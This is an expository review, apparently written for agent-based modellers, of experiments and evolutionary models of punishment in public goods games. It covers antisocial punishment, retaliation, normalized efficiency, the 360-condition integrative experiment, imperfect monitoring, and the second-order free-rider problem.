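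These experiments mainly tested conformity, the idea that people punish whoever departs from what most others do. Partners cooperated 60 percent of the time for some participants and 40 percent for the rest, and participants knew from the instructions what the majority would do. If conformity drives antisocial punishment, defectors should punish cooperators more when cooperation is less common, but in both experiments they punished them less. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting against a cooperator is more embarrassing when cooperation is common, which makes the defector more resentful. People did punish defectors more when most partners cooperated, as conformity predicts, but a stronger norm of cooperation could also explain that result. The results are strong evidence against conformity in pairs, but most of the evidence for it comes from larger groups, where the pressure to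 conform may be stronger.

Rivalry could account for some of the remaining antisocial punishment. At e = 3, a player who spends one token on punishment gains two relative to the target, regardless of what the target contributed. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review evidence that people often punish to improve their relative position. The best support comes from experiments at e = 1, where punishment can't change the gap between two players. In those experiments, antisocial punishment is extremely rare compared with punishment of free riders. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment they discuss, defectors stopped punishing altogether at e = 1, while cooperators continued.

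The 16-city data are less clear on whether rivalry motivates punishment. In most cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. Players may be attacking their closest competitors, since the most generous members earn the least and don't threaten anyone's rank. But some punishers may also want moderate contributors to give more, as Herrmann and colleagues suggest.

The motive a model assumes for antisocial punishment affects its predictions when the rules change. If the motive is rivalry, antisocial punishment should nearly disappear at e = 1, and a model that uses a fixed rate measured at e = 3 would overstate it there. If the motive is revenge, it should depend on how many fines the agent has received, and it should be rare in groups that never start punishing. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more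 readily excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Several of these motives could produce that pattern, so it doesn't show which one is responsible.

### When the target can strike back

Most punishment experiments hide the punisher's identity, which makes direct revenge impossible. When Nikiforakis (2008) made revenge possible in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, cooperators became less willing to punish and cooperation broke down. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports a smaller version of the experiment that shows how this happened.

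The game used Fehr and Gächter's schedule of fees and fines and added a third stage, in which participants learned how many points each of the others had assigned to them and could pay to punish those people in return. Nobody else could punish at this stage. Players' labels changed every round, so participants could not take revenge on a particular person in the next round.

Partners retaliated against 30 percent of the 91 fines they received, and strangers retaliated against 25 percent of 136. Retaliation was usually at least as heavy as the original punishment. Among partners, 44 percent of retaliators assigned as many points as they had received, and another 41 percent assigned more.

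Partners contributed 8.4 tokens on average, compared with 3.5 when they could not punish at all. In control groups with ordinary punishment, the average was 14.8. By the final round, contributions had fallen to 2.7 in the groups with counter-punishment, against 12.5 in the control groups. Strangers contributed more than without punishment in two sessions and less in the third. (Nikiforakis gives their overall average as 3.8 tokens, but the three session averages imply about 5.0.)

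The threat of retaliation probably did more harm than retaliation itself. Participants imposed fewer fines than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free riding to punish. Fines were also less effective, with only about 30 percent of recipients increasing their next contribution, compared with more than three quarters in the earlier experiment.

Retaliation raises the cost of punishing. Suppose that e = 3 and that targets retaliate point for point 30 percent of the time. A punisher who spends one token to remove three then expects to lose another 0.9 tokens to retaliation. The total cost is 1.9 tokens, so the effective value of e is about 1.6, which is in the range where contributions failed to rise in the London experiment. An agent that plans ahead should therefore account for expected retaliation before it punishes, and a model that adds retaliation without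 this foresight will probably produce too many fines.

Counter-punishment is less damaging when people can talk. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) studied groups whose members kept the same identification numbers throughout, so everyone could follow each person's record. Communication increased contributions whether or not counter-punishment was possible, and the study found no loss of cooperation compared with earlier results from games without counter-punishment. The collapse that Nikiforakis observed may therefore depend on players being unable to talk or recognise each other. Retaliation is also a problem for theory, and Raihani and Bshary point out that most evolutionary models in which punishment sustains cooperation exclude it.

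### Litter at the railway station

Outside the laboratory, people who object to someone's behaviour usually have to do so face to face. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) tested how people respond in person to littering at two railway stations in Cologne. An actor threw either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish containing the same cup onto the platform near a passenger standing alone, while a colleague recorded the passenger's reaction. Asking the actor to pick up the litter or expressing disapproval counted as punishment.

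In half of the 404 trials, the actor then dropped some books, so the passenger could also punish by withholding help.

| Reaction | Coffee cup | Large bag |
|---|---|---|
| Punished directly, no books dropped | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Punished directly, books dropped | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Helped pick up the books | 13.0% | 11.8% |

None of these differences between cup and bag was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment at the same location, 42.9 percent of passengers helped someone who had not littered. People therefore penalised littering, but did not penalise the larger offence more.

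This is very different from the laboratory pattern. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, participants spent about 2.25 times as much on punishing large shortfalls as on small ones. Balafoutas and colleagues calculated that a similar increase would have raised the rate of direct punishment from about 26 to 58 percent, an increase their sample was large enough to detect. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory figure measures money spent and the field figure counts people. The reprimands for the bag were no harsher than those for the cup, but there were only 59 reprimands to compare.

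The size of the offence did affect how passengers felt. In surveys at the same stations, people judged the bag worse than the cup and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. Among those who said they would be bothered but would not intervene, 54 percent gave fear of retaliation as a reason in the cup case and 67 percent in the bag case. A worse offence seems to make people both angrier and more afraid of the offender, and on the platform the two effects roughly cancelled out. But fear can't explain why passengers withheld help equally in both cases. The survey answers suggest that people who withhold help consider even a small offence sufficient reason.

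For agents that meet as identifiable strangers, a fixed chance of punishing any violation may therefore be more realistic than punishment that increases with the size of the violation, as it does in anonymous games. A fixed chance still gives agents a reason to obey the norm, but those who break it anyway have no reason to commit a smaller violation.

### A targeting function with numbers

For anonymous public goods games, the 16-city data are detailed enough to estimate the slopes. A simple version of the targeting function starts with player i's inclination to punish player j:

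inclination = k + u · shortfall + v · excess + w · (punishment i received last round) + noise

The shortfall is how far j's contribution is below i's, and the excess is how far it is above. Only one of them can be positive. The player spends the resulting amount if it is positive, and nothing otherwise.

Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) fitted an equation of this form in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*. They allowed for two types of player and inferred from the data who belonged to which. Type F players, 65 percent of the total, punish free riders and spare people who contribute more than they do (u = 0.597, v = −0.279). Type AF players, the other 35 percent, punish both people who contribute less than they do and people who contribute more (u = 0.201, v = 0.116). For both types, w is 0.214 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.66.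 The base level k falls as the punisher's own contribution rises and as the game goes on, then jumps in the final round.

In this account, societies differ mainly in their mix of types. Type AF players made up about 18 to 22 percent of participants in the English-speaking, Protestant European and Confucian groups of cities, and 44 to 59 percent in the ex-communist and Arabic-speaking groups. The table applies the estimates to two hypothetical societies, with 20 and 55 percent Type AF. It shows how much a punisher who contributed 10 tokens is expected to spend in round five when the other two members also averaged 10 (k is then about −3.9).

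| Target's contribution | Type F | Type AF | Society with 20% AF | Society with 55% AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 20, if the punisher received 6 points last round | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Raising a contribution from 0 to 20 tokens costs a player 12 tokens. With three such punishers and e = 3, it saves the player about 20 tokens in fines in the first society but only about 12 in the second. Contributing is therefore clearly worthwhile in the first society and roughly breaks even in the second, although the price of punishment is the same in both.

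The estimates imply that Type AF players spend much less on punishing free riders than Type F players do, so free riders are punished less in the second society. Yet punishment of free riders barely differed between the real cities. The shared value of k may partly explain this discrepancy, because the constants differed noticeably when Bruhin and colleagues fitted each type separately. The mix of types also doesn't explain why there was so much antisocial punishment in Athens and Istanbul, which together had only 24 percent Type AF players. A modeller interested in a particular city can fit the function directly to the data that Herrmann and colleagues released in 2017.

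Type AF is also not clearly a permanent trait. Of the 314 participants classified as Type AF in the first five rounds, only 153 were classified that way again in the last five. Bruhin and colleagues describe the types as mostly stable because 76 percent of all participants stayed in the same category, but most of those were Type F throughout. The published version of the study (2020) also separates out the 17.7 percent of participants who never punished anyone, which leaves 30.3 percent as Type AF. Simulated agents should probably be able to start and stop punishing antisocially.

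Participants in the experiment didn't know who had punished them, so the retaliation term w raises spending on every target equally. If agents can identify their punishers, the term should apply only to them, and its size has to come from counter-punishment experiments instead.

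## When punishment raises or lowers group earnings

Egas and Riedl's results showed that higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings. In the 16-city experiment, average earnings were lower with punishment in 13 of the cities, according to National Geographic's *Winners don't punish*. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a long game designed so that contributing was inefficient for the group, which meant that enforcing contributions lowered the group's earnings.

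### Measuring what the group gains

Raw earnings are hard to compare between games, because some games offer much more to gain from cooperation than others. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, therefore use normalized efficiency:

normalized efficiency = (group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

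Both benchmarks assume that nobody punishes or rewards anyone. In the standard four-player game they are 80 and 128 tokens. A group with one free rider earns 116, an efficiency of 0.75. If each of the three contributors then spends two tokens on fining the free rider at e = 3, the total drops to 92 and efficiency to 0.25. If the fines persuade the free rider to contribute everything from then on, efficiency in each later round is 1 instead of 0.75, and the group recovers the loss in two rounds.

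When a punishment point costs one token and players can't reward each other, the measure splits into two parts:

normalized efficiency = (average contribution / y) − (1 + e) · P / [(na − 1) · y]

Here P is the average number of points each player assigns per round. The first part is the share of the endowment that players contribute, and the second is the share of the possible gain that fees and fines use up. At e = 3 in the standard game, one point per player per round uses up a third of the possible gain. If a falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the same amount of punishment uses up all of it, because cooperation now produces so little. Efficiency can therefore fall below zero, which means the group would have earned more if everyone had kept their tokens and punished no one.

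### An experiment with 360 conditions

More than 2,500 papers deal with punishment in these games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most experiments vary one or two features and hold the rest constant, which makes it hard to compare the importance of features or to see how they combine. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 at once:

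| Feature | Range or options |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Number of rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Marginal return, a | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contribution type | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Framing | endowment starts with the player (opt-in) or in the common project (opt-out) |
| Chat between players | on or off |
| Others' earnings | visible or hidden |
| Identity of those who punish or reward | revealed or hidden |
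| Length of the game | known or unknown to players |
| Punishment | available or not |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Punishment effectiveness, e | 1 to 4 |
| Reward | available or not |
| Coins granted per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every experiment was a pair of games with the same settings, one with punishment and one without. In the first wave, 3,618 participants played in 320 conditions, with roughly one game in each. The second wave had another 3,482 participants and tested 20 new combinations of settings, chosen at random and registered in advance. Each combination was played 8 to 12 times with and without punishment. The 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions. A later version, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, appeared in *Science* in April 2026 with the same sample and range of effects.

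| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Efficiency without punishment | Efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, punishment made people contribute more and earn less, although the loss in the second wave just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Averaged by game, punishment in the first wave raised contributions by about 0.06 of the endowment and lowered efficiency by 0.09. Using the split above and ignoring rewards, fees and fines must have used up about 0.15 of the possible gain, more than twice what the extra contributions added.

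These groups had little to gain from punishment but could still lose a lot to fines. Players without punishment already contributed 73 percent of their endowment, compared with 24 percent in the London experiment. Half the settings allowed chat and half used the opt-out default, which may explain some of the difference.

The effect of punishment also varied widely around these averages. To estimate effects from single games, Alsobay and colleagues sorted the first-wave settings into 20 clusters of similar games. Punishment lowered efficiency in 15 of them. Its effect ranged from a 44 percent drop in efficiency, from 0.78 to 0.44, to a 43 percent rise, from 0.56 to 0.80.

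The largest fall, 0.34, has a standard error of 0.22, so it could be due to chance, whereas the largest rise is more than three times its standard error. The second wave is more reliable because it repeated each setting. Its effects ranged from a 44 percent fall (0.72 to 0.40) to a 29 percent rise (0.63 to 0.81). Real differences between settings accounted for only a little over a third of the variation in these estimates, and sampling error accounted for the rest. The true effects do differ between settings, but probably over a narrower range than −44 to +43 percent.

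### Which features matter

To find out where punishment helps, Alsobay and colleagues fitted statistical models to the first wave. Each model predicted efficiency with punishment from a game's settings and the group's efficiency without punishment. For this task, they measured efficiency as the simpler ratio of actual earnings to earnings under full cooperation. The best model was an elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero) with a term for every pair of features. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the second-wave settings and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

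Shuffling the values for communication increased the prediction error by 60 percent. Framing came next at 18 percent, followed by contribution type, then the number of rounds at 11.5 percent. The visibility of others' earnings also ranked high, and the availability of rewards added 4.6 percent. Communication, rewards and a higher marginal return consistently improved results under punishment, but the effect of marginal return was too small to help much with prediction. Chat may help because players can agree on what to contribute and whom to fine, which would reduce arbitrary punishment and retaliation, but the experiment doesn't test this.

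The other leading features worked in combination:

- More rounds made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat, and less so when they could see each other's earnings.
- The opt-out default helped when players could contribute any amount, but hurt when they had to contribute all or nothing. Visible earnings weakened the benefit and worsened the harm.

Punishment effectiveness had almost no predictive value, which is surprising given how much it mattered in London. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than the price of a fine, or that their model fitted noise in this feature. Alternatively, a stronger fine may deter more but also destroy more each time someone uses it, so the effects on earnings partly cancel. Shuffling also measures a feature's usefulness across the whole range of games, so a feature can score near zero and still be decisive in one of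 them.

People did poorly at the same prediction task. The elastic net explained 53 percent of the variance in the second wave, while the average forecast of 53 academics explained 2 percent and that of 500 laypeople 5 percent. None of the 553 individuals beat the model, though the best layperson came very close. Only six of the academics were recruited through the team's direct invitations to people who had published public goods papers, so this is weak evidence about specialists. With just 20 settings to predict, the model's lead over the academics' average fell slightly short of statistical significance.

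### Longer games

Punishment lowers group earnings at first but raises them over time if early fines establish a norm that later needs little enforcement. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a summary from the University of Nottingham, describes how Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this. Groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds, with a = 0.5 and e = 3. Punishment raised contributions in both games, but it moderately reduced earnings in the short game and greatly increased them in the long one. Players in the long game rarely had to punish, because the possibility of a fine was usually enough.

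Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, put the advantage in that 50-round game at 2.98 tokens per player per round, or about 0.30 in normalized efficiency. They then tested whether the advantage would persist if players could retaliate. Groups of four played the standard game for 30 rounds at e = 3. One treatment had a single, anonymous punishment stage per round. In another, players kept fixed identities, and each round had further punishment stages for as long as anyone kept punishing and had the tokens to do so. The table shows their results converted to normalized efficiency.

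| | Efficiency, rounds 1–15 | Efficiency, rounds 16–30 | Share contributed, rounds 16–30 | Lost to fees and fines, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0.29 | 0.22 | 22% | – |
| One anonymous stage | 0.30 | 0.64 | 74% | 0.10 |
| Repeated stages, fixed identities | 0.29 | 0.36 | 63% | 0.27 |

In the first half, the gains from extra contributions almost exactly offset the cost of punishment in both treatments. In the second half, spending on punishment fell by about 70 percent with a single stage, and earnings rose well above those without punishment. With repeated stages, spending fell by only about a quarter, and earnings were higher than without punishment, but not significantly. Most of the continued punishment came from two of the ten groups, whose members were feuding.

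None of these groups could chat, so their results seem to contradict the finding that extra rounds help only when players communicate. The laboratory evidence is stronger for the game it used, which had small groups, free choice of contribution, hidden earnings and low cooperation without punishment. The interaction that Alsobay and colleagues found is an average over many other kinds of game, most of which started with far more cooperation and none of which lasted more than 30 rounds.

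A known final round also affects results. Discover reports that average earnings in the 50-round game dropped sharply in round 50, when some players took their last chance to free ride or to punish without consequences. Simulations should record earnings round by round, because an average over the whole run mixes the cost of setting up a norm, the later gains and the final drop.

### Larger groups

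Alsobay and colleagues did not find group size among the leading predictors, even though it ranged from 2 to 20. Its effect is hard to isolate because the possible gain depends on both n and a. If a stays at 0.4 as a group grows from 4 to 20 players, a player still gains 12 tokens by free riding, but each contributed token produces 8 tokens instead of 1.6. One punishment point per player at e = 3 then uses up 3 percent of the possible gain instead of 33 percent.

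If the modeller instead holds the multiplier na at 1.6, the relative cost of punishment stays at 33 percent, but a falls to 0.08 and the gain from free riding rises to 18.4 tokens. Punishment can look better or worse in large groups depending on whether the simulation fixes a or na, even if agents behave the same way.

The same issue affects the 360 conditions. Because *a* could not exceed 0.7, the multiplier was at most 1.4 in a pair but could reach 14 in a group of 20. Small groups therefore had less to gain from cooperation, and fines reduced their normalized efficiency more.

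### Mistakes about who contributed

In all the experiments above, players saw exactly what the others had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner added errors to this information in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. Their 339 participants played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three with a = 0.5, and could contribute only all or nothing. In half the treatments, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing to the group as no contribution, and players knew this. A decision not to contribute was always shown correctly.

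Punishment was absent, regular (e = 3) or strong (e = 6, with no limit on how much of a player's income it could remove). The last two columns show the results as normalized efficiency.

| | Share contributed | Lost to fees and fines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, no punishment | 28% | – | 0.28 |
| Accurate records, e = 3 | 62% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Accurate records, e = 6 | 88% | 0.34 | 0.54 |
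| 10% errors, no punishment | 20% | – | 0.20 |
| 10% errors, e = 3 | 48% | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 10% errors, e = 6 | 80% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

With errors, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left groups poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment brought earnings back to roughly their level without punishment. The comparison between regular and strong punishment is statistically solid, but the one between regular punishment and none is less so, because it was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test on group averages (p = 0.319).

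Errors prevent punishment from fading. Even if all three players contribute, there is a 27 percent chance each round that at least one will look like a free rider. Players fined despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker when their own record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had fined them, but it didn't disappear. Earnings with regular punishment had stabilised by the second half of the game, so a longer game would probably not have improved them.

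In the accurate-record treatments, regular punishment raised efficiency by only 0.09 over 50 rounds, which was not significant, compared with about 0.30 in the experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton. Ambrus and Greiner copied that design closely, except that players had to contribute all or none of their endowment. Participants also came from a different university, but the smaller gain is consistent with the larger experiment, where contribution type mattered.

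### Sampling games instead of picking one

Simulations of punishment commonly fix one group size, one marginal return and e = 3, then vary a single parameter. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* calls the choice of the fee-to-fine ratio "essentially arbitrary" and predicts that it will interact with the length of the game. A simulated group that earns well under punishment at one setting may therefore earn poorly at a similar one.

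Testing every combination is rarely practical. Two values for each of 13 features already give 8,192 settings. Alsobay and colleagues instead used a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a space of many dimensions more evenly than random draws. A modeller can adapt their procedure as follows:

1. Choose a range for each feature of the game, and add the settings of the learning process, such as β and μ for imitators or α, γ and ε for Q-learners. Use a logarithmic scale for rates that span several orders of magnitude.
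2. Generate a scrambled Sobol sequence whose length is a power of two, such as 256. Each point is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Stretch each number to the range of its feature, and round it for features with two options.
3. Set the marginal return after the group size, with a = 1/n + u · (0.7 − 1/n), where u is the number from the sequence. Drawing a independently could produce games in which contributing makes the group poorer. For n = 11 and u = 0.4, for example, a is about 0.33 and the multiplier about 3.7. Leave out u = 0, where there is nothing to gain and normalized efficiency is undefined.
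4. Run every setting with and without punishment, and record contributions, spending on punishment and normalized efficiency separately.
5. Fit a model with interactions to the results, then test its predictions on new, randomly drawn settings with many runs each.

The early part of a Sobol sequence also covers the space fairly evenly, so the modeller can stop when the budget runs out. Alsobay and colleagues generated 256 combinations and used the first 181, apart from three that they skipped by mistake. Repetition matters most in the last step. Their model's predictions were off by about 13 percentage points for single games in the first wave, but by only 4.5 for averages over 8 to 12 games.

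Reward needs particular care if agents optimise well. In one game, 15 participants used the chat to organise themselves and spent all their coins on rewarding one another, and the group earned many times what it would have earned from full cooperation. Alsobay and colleagues excluded this game as an outlier. Artificial agents could routinely do the same wherever a coin spent on reward gives the recipient more than one coin, and their high earnings would then have little to do with the public good.

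The fitted model for human groups can't replace this work, because its participants came mainly from the United States, Britain and Canada, and artificial agents may respond differently to the same features. In the MIT Sloan release, Almaatouq, one of the researchers, similarly advises policymakers to run such an experiment in the setting they care about. The human data are public, so a modeller can run artificial agents through the 20 second-wave settings and check whether punishment helps and harms them in the same games as it did people.

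## The second-order free-rider problem

Experimenters can take the willingness to punish for granted, because their participants bring it with them. A modeller whose agents copy successful behaviour has to explain why punishers survive at all. A contributor who leaves the fining to others, called a second-order free rider, enjoys the same cooperation as a punisher and saves the fees. As Henrich and Boyd describe it, people who punish free riders provide a public good of their own, which contributors who don't punish can exploit. The argument has four premises:

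1. Punishing costs the punisher something.
2. Everyone in the group benefits when punishment deters free riding, including contributors who never punish.
3. Behaviour spreads because agents copy those who earn more.
4. Once free riders have taken over, a rare punisher can't get back in.

If all four hold, contributors who don't punish replace the punishers, free riders replace the contributors, and the population stays there.

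*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses a game in which five players can each contribute 1, and the program triples the total and splits it equally among those taking part. Each punisher then pays a fee of 0.3 to fine each free rider 1. With three punishers, one contributor who doesn't punish and one free rider, the four contributions turn into 12 and everyone receives 2.4. The contributor ends with 1.4, while each punisher also pays one fee and ends with 1.1. The free rider pays three fines and ends with −0.6.

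Free riding is now the worst choice, but the contributor who doesn't punish earns the most, so an agent that copies the highest earner will copy that contributor. If two of the punishers switch, the free rider pays only one fine and earns 1.4, the same as the contributors who don't punish. If the last punisher switches too, the free rider earns 2.4. Punishment also can't easily restart. A lone punisher among four free riders gets 0.6 from the project, pays 1 to contribute and 1.2 in fees, and ends with −1.6, against −0.4 for each free rider.

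The punisher's disadvantage is 0.3 for each free rider in the group, so it disappears when everybody contributes. Punishers and second-order free riders then earn the same, and their numbers drift at random until so few punishers remain that free riders can invade. Several of the models below depend on how slow this drift is.

### Competition between groups

Agents might adopt a behaviour for reasons other than its earnings. Hauert and colleagues mention conformity, the tendency to copy whatever is common, which can protect punishers once they are in the majority. An influential model by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), relies on conflict between groups instead. *Model 11*, a programming tutorial, rebuilds it in R with these default values:

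| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | 128 |
| Group size, n | 4, then varied |
| Payoff before any costs | 1 |
| Cost of contributing | 0.2 |
| Chance of failing to contribute by mistake | 0.02 |
| Fee for each player fined | 0.2/n |
| Fine from each punisher | 0.8/n |
| Chance that the role model comes from another group | 0.01 |
| Chance that a pair of groups fights | 0.015 |
| Mutation rate, μ | 0.01 |

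One group starts with only punishers and the other 127 with only free riders. Each time step has five stages:

1. Punishers and ordinary contributors pay the cost of contributing, unless they make a mistake. Contributions bring no payoff to group members and matter only in fights.
2. Punishers fine everyone in their group who failed to contribute.
3. Each agent picks a role model and copies it with a probability equal to the model's payoff divided by the sum of their two payoffs.
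4. The program pairs the groups at random, and some pairs fight. The first group wins with probability ½ + (d₂ − d₁)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of each group that failed to contribute. The losing group becomes a copy of the winner.
5. A few agents mutate into one of the other two types.

Free riding stops being advantageous once punishers make up more than about a quarter of a group, because their combined fines then exceed the 0.2 a free rider gains by not contributing. In a group of 32 where everyone intends to contribute, punishers only have to fine mistakes, which lowers each punisher's payoff by about 0.004 per step. A free rider in a group without punishers keeps the full 0.2 advantage over contributors, which is about fifty times as large. Occasional fights can offset the small disadvantage of punishing, but not the large disadvantage of contributing among unpunished free riders.

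| Setting | Share of contributors and punishers |
|---|---|
| n = 4 | 0.84 |
| n = 32 | 0.70 |
| n = 32, no punishment | 0.10 |
| n = 32, no fights | 0.16 |
| n = 32, 5% of role models from other groups | 0.42 |

Each figure is an average over the second half of a single 2,000-step run. Cooperation declined further as groups grew to 64, the largest size in the tutorial, but it held up even in large groups when the chance of a fight was 0.03.

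The fighting rate comes from estimates for small-scale societies. The tutorial gives no field estimate for mixing between groups, although raising it from 1 to 5 percent reduced cooperation by more than a third. The model also assumes that a defeated group takes on the winner's exact composition, which makes selection through each fight very strong.

### The option to stay out

Hauert and colleagues keep a single population of 100 agents and let agents refuse to play. This removes the premise that punishers can't become common again once they are rare. The program repeatedly offers the game to random groups of five. An agent who stays out earns a fixed 1, which is less than the 2 each player earns when everyone contributes but more than the 0 each earns when everyone free rides. If only one agent wants to play, there is no game and that agent also earns 1.

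The option to stay out lets the population escape universal free riding. When most agents stay out, the few who play meet in small groups, where punishing reduces a punisher's payoff only a little. In a group of two punishers and one free rider, the punishers earn 0.7 each and the free rider earns 0. Without punishment, the two contributors would earn 1 each and the free rider 2.

If mutations are rare enough, the population is nearly always uniform, and its history depends on how easily a single newcomer takes over:

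| Existing population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | stays out | 25% |
| Agents who stay out | contributes, with or without punishing | 7% |
| Contributors who don't punish | free rides | 8% |
| Punishers | contributes but doesn't punish | 1% |

The last figure is due to drift alone, which gives a single agent in a population of 100 a 1 percent chance of taking over. The population therefore enters the punishing state as easily as the non-punishing one, but leaves it much more slowly. In the long run, it consists almost entirely of punishers 72 percent of the time, non-punishing contributors 14 percent, non-players 9 percent and free riders 5 percent. If participation is compulsory, it consists almost entirely of free riders 100 percent of the time.

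Harsher rules don't increase the punishers' share. Fining contributors who fail to punish has little effect, because their failure is visible only when a free rider is present, and punishers, non-punishing contributors and free riders rarely coexist. Fining agents who stay out makes it harder for punishers to establish themselves, which lowers their share from 72 to 40 percent.

### When every type can punish

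In that model, only contributors can punish, and in the basic version they can punish only free riders. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removes both restrictions. Each agent contributes, free rides or stays out, and separately decides whether to fine each of those three types, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. Across 100,000 random sets of payoffs, contributors averaged 34 percent of the population without punishment and 87 percent when the only punishment allowed was contributors fining free riders. With all 24 strategies available, their share fell back to 34 percent.

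The three most common strategies, with shares of 20 to 22 percent each, were contributors who fine free riders, free riders who fine non-players, and non-players who fine contributors. Each fines the type that would otherwise replace it, so punishment slows the whole cycle instead of favouring contributors. Many of the sampled fines were implausibly large, averaging more than seven times the cost of contributing. But the outcome was much the same with the payoffs that Hauert and colleagues used, so the size of the fines doesn't explain it.

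Rand and Nowak also tested whether people who opt out punish like the non-players in their model. They let 196 online participants choose between a fixed payment and a public goods game, then put everyone in a compulsory game with punishment. Those who had chosen the payment spent more on punishing the highest contributors. The finding is only suggestive, since later field experiments found that most antisocial punishment came from low contributors.

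García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, objected to involving non-players in punishment, since someone who stays home from a group hunt can't see who contributed. If non-players can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, including free riders who fine contributors. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compare all three versions and find that the nine-strategy model supports as much cooperation as the original four-strategy model when selection is strong. The collapse therefore depends on allowing punishment by or against non-players, and a modeller can check whether the situation being simulated allows it.

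This reply works when mutations are rare. Hauser, Nowak and Rand simulated higher mutation rates in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* and found that cooperation failed in the nine-strategy version too. Frequent mutation keeps supplying every strategy, including agents who fine contributors, and these agents cancel the effect of those who fine free riders. When only prosocial punishment is available, frequent mutation helps cooperation instead, even in a compulsory game.

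People seem closer to the high-mutation case, since imitation couldn't explain about 25 percent of choices in the grid experiments. But these models assume that a mutating agent is as likely to start fining contributors as free riders. Rand and Nowak's reanalysis of the 16-city data suggests otherwise for most cities. In 11 of them, participants were significantly more likely to punish people who contributed less than they did. Mutation weighted towards prosocial punishment would fit those cities better, while equal weights may suit the other five.

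Antisocial punishers also face a second-order free-rider problem, because free riders who fine contributors pay a fee that other free riders avoid. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) reports that in spatial models this second-order free riding is enough to make prosocial punishment effective again.

### Paying into a punishment fund

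Contributors who don't punish are hard to sanction because nobody can identify them while everyone contributes. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, solve this with pool punishment, in which agents pay into a fund before the game, much as people pay taxes for a police force. Anyone who hasn't paid is visible immediately, and the fund can fine them, so they no longer share the benefit for free.

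In the model, contributing costs 1 and supporting the fund costs another 0.7. Each supporter adds 0.7 to the fine on every offender. If all five players contribute and support the fund, each earns 1.3. A player who contributes but doesn't support the fund saves 0.7. If the fund fines only free riders, supporters earn less than this player even when there is nobody to fine. If the fund also fines non-supporters, the player saves 0.7 but is fined 2.8.

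The table gives the long-run results for 100 agents who always copy higher earners, rarely mutate and can stay out of the game. Peer punishers fine others individually after the game.

| Types of punisher available | Only free riders fined | Non-punishing contributors also fined |
|---|---|---|
| Fund supporters | 14% fund supporters | 100% fund supporters |
| Peer punishers | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
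| Both | 95% peer punishers | 100% fund supporters |

The fund is stable, but its supporters earn 1.3 each, while members of a population of peer punishers earn 2 each when nobody free rides. As in the earlier model, free riders take over if participation is compulsory.

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested these predictions with groups of five students. Contributing, supporting the fund and fining one person directly each cost €0.50, and each fine was €1.00. In the last ten rounds, the rules also fined contributors who didn't punish. In the eight groups with both systems, a majority of players supported the fund in 87.5 percent of those rounds. Direct punishment almost disappeared, and average earnings fell substantially. Before that rule took effect, players used the fund slightly more than direct punishment, whereas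 the model predicts that peer punishers win.

The experimenters imposed the fines on non-supporters, so the result shows that people will join such a system, not that they would create one. Participants also couldn't set up a fund to fine contributors. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows such antisocial funds and lets agents respond to whichever funds exist, which gives 65 strategies. If agents can't see the funds before they choose, antisocial funds reduce cooperation. If they can, the population settles into a stable mixture of supporters of a prosocial fund and opportunists, who contribute only when such a fund exists.

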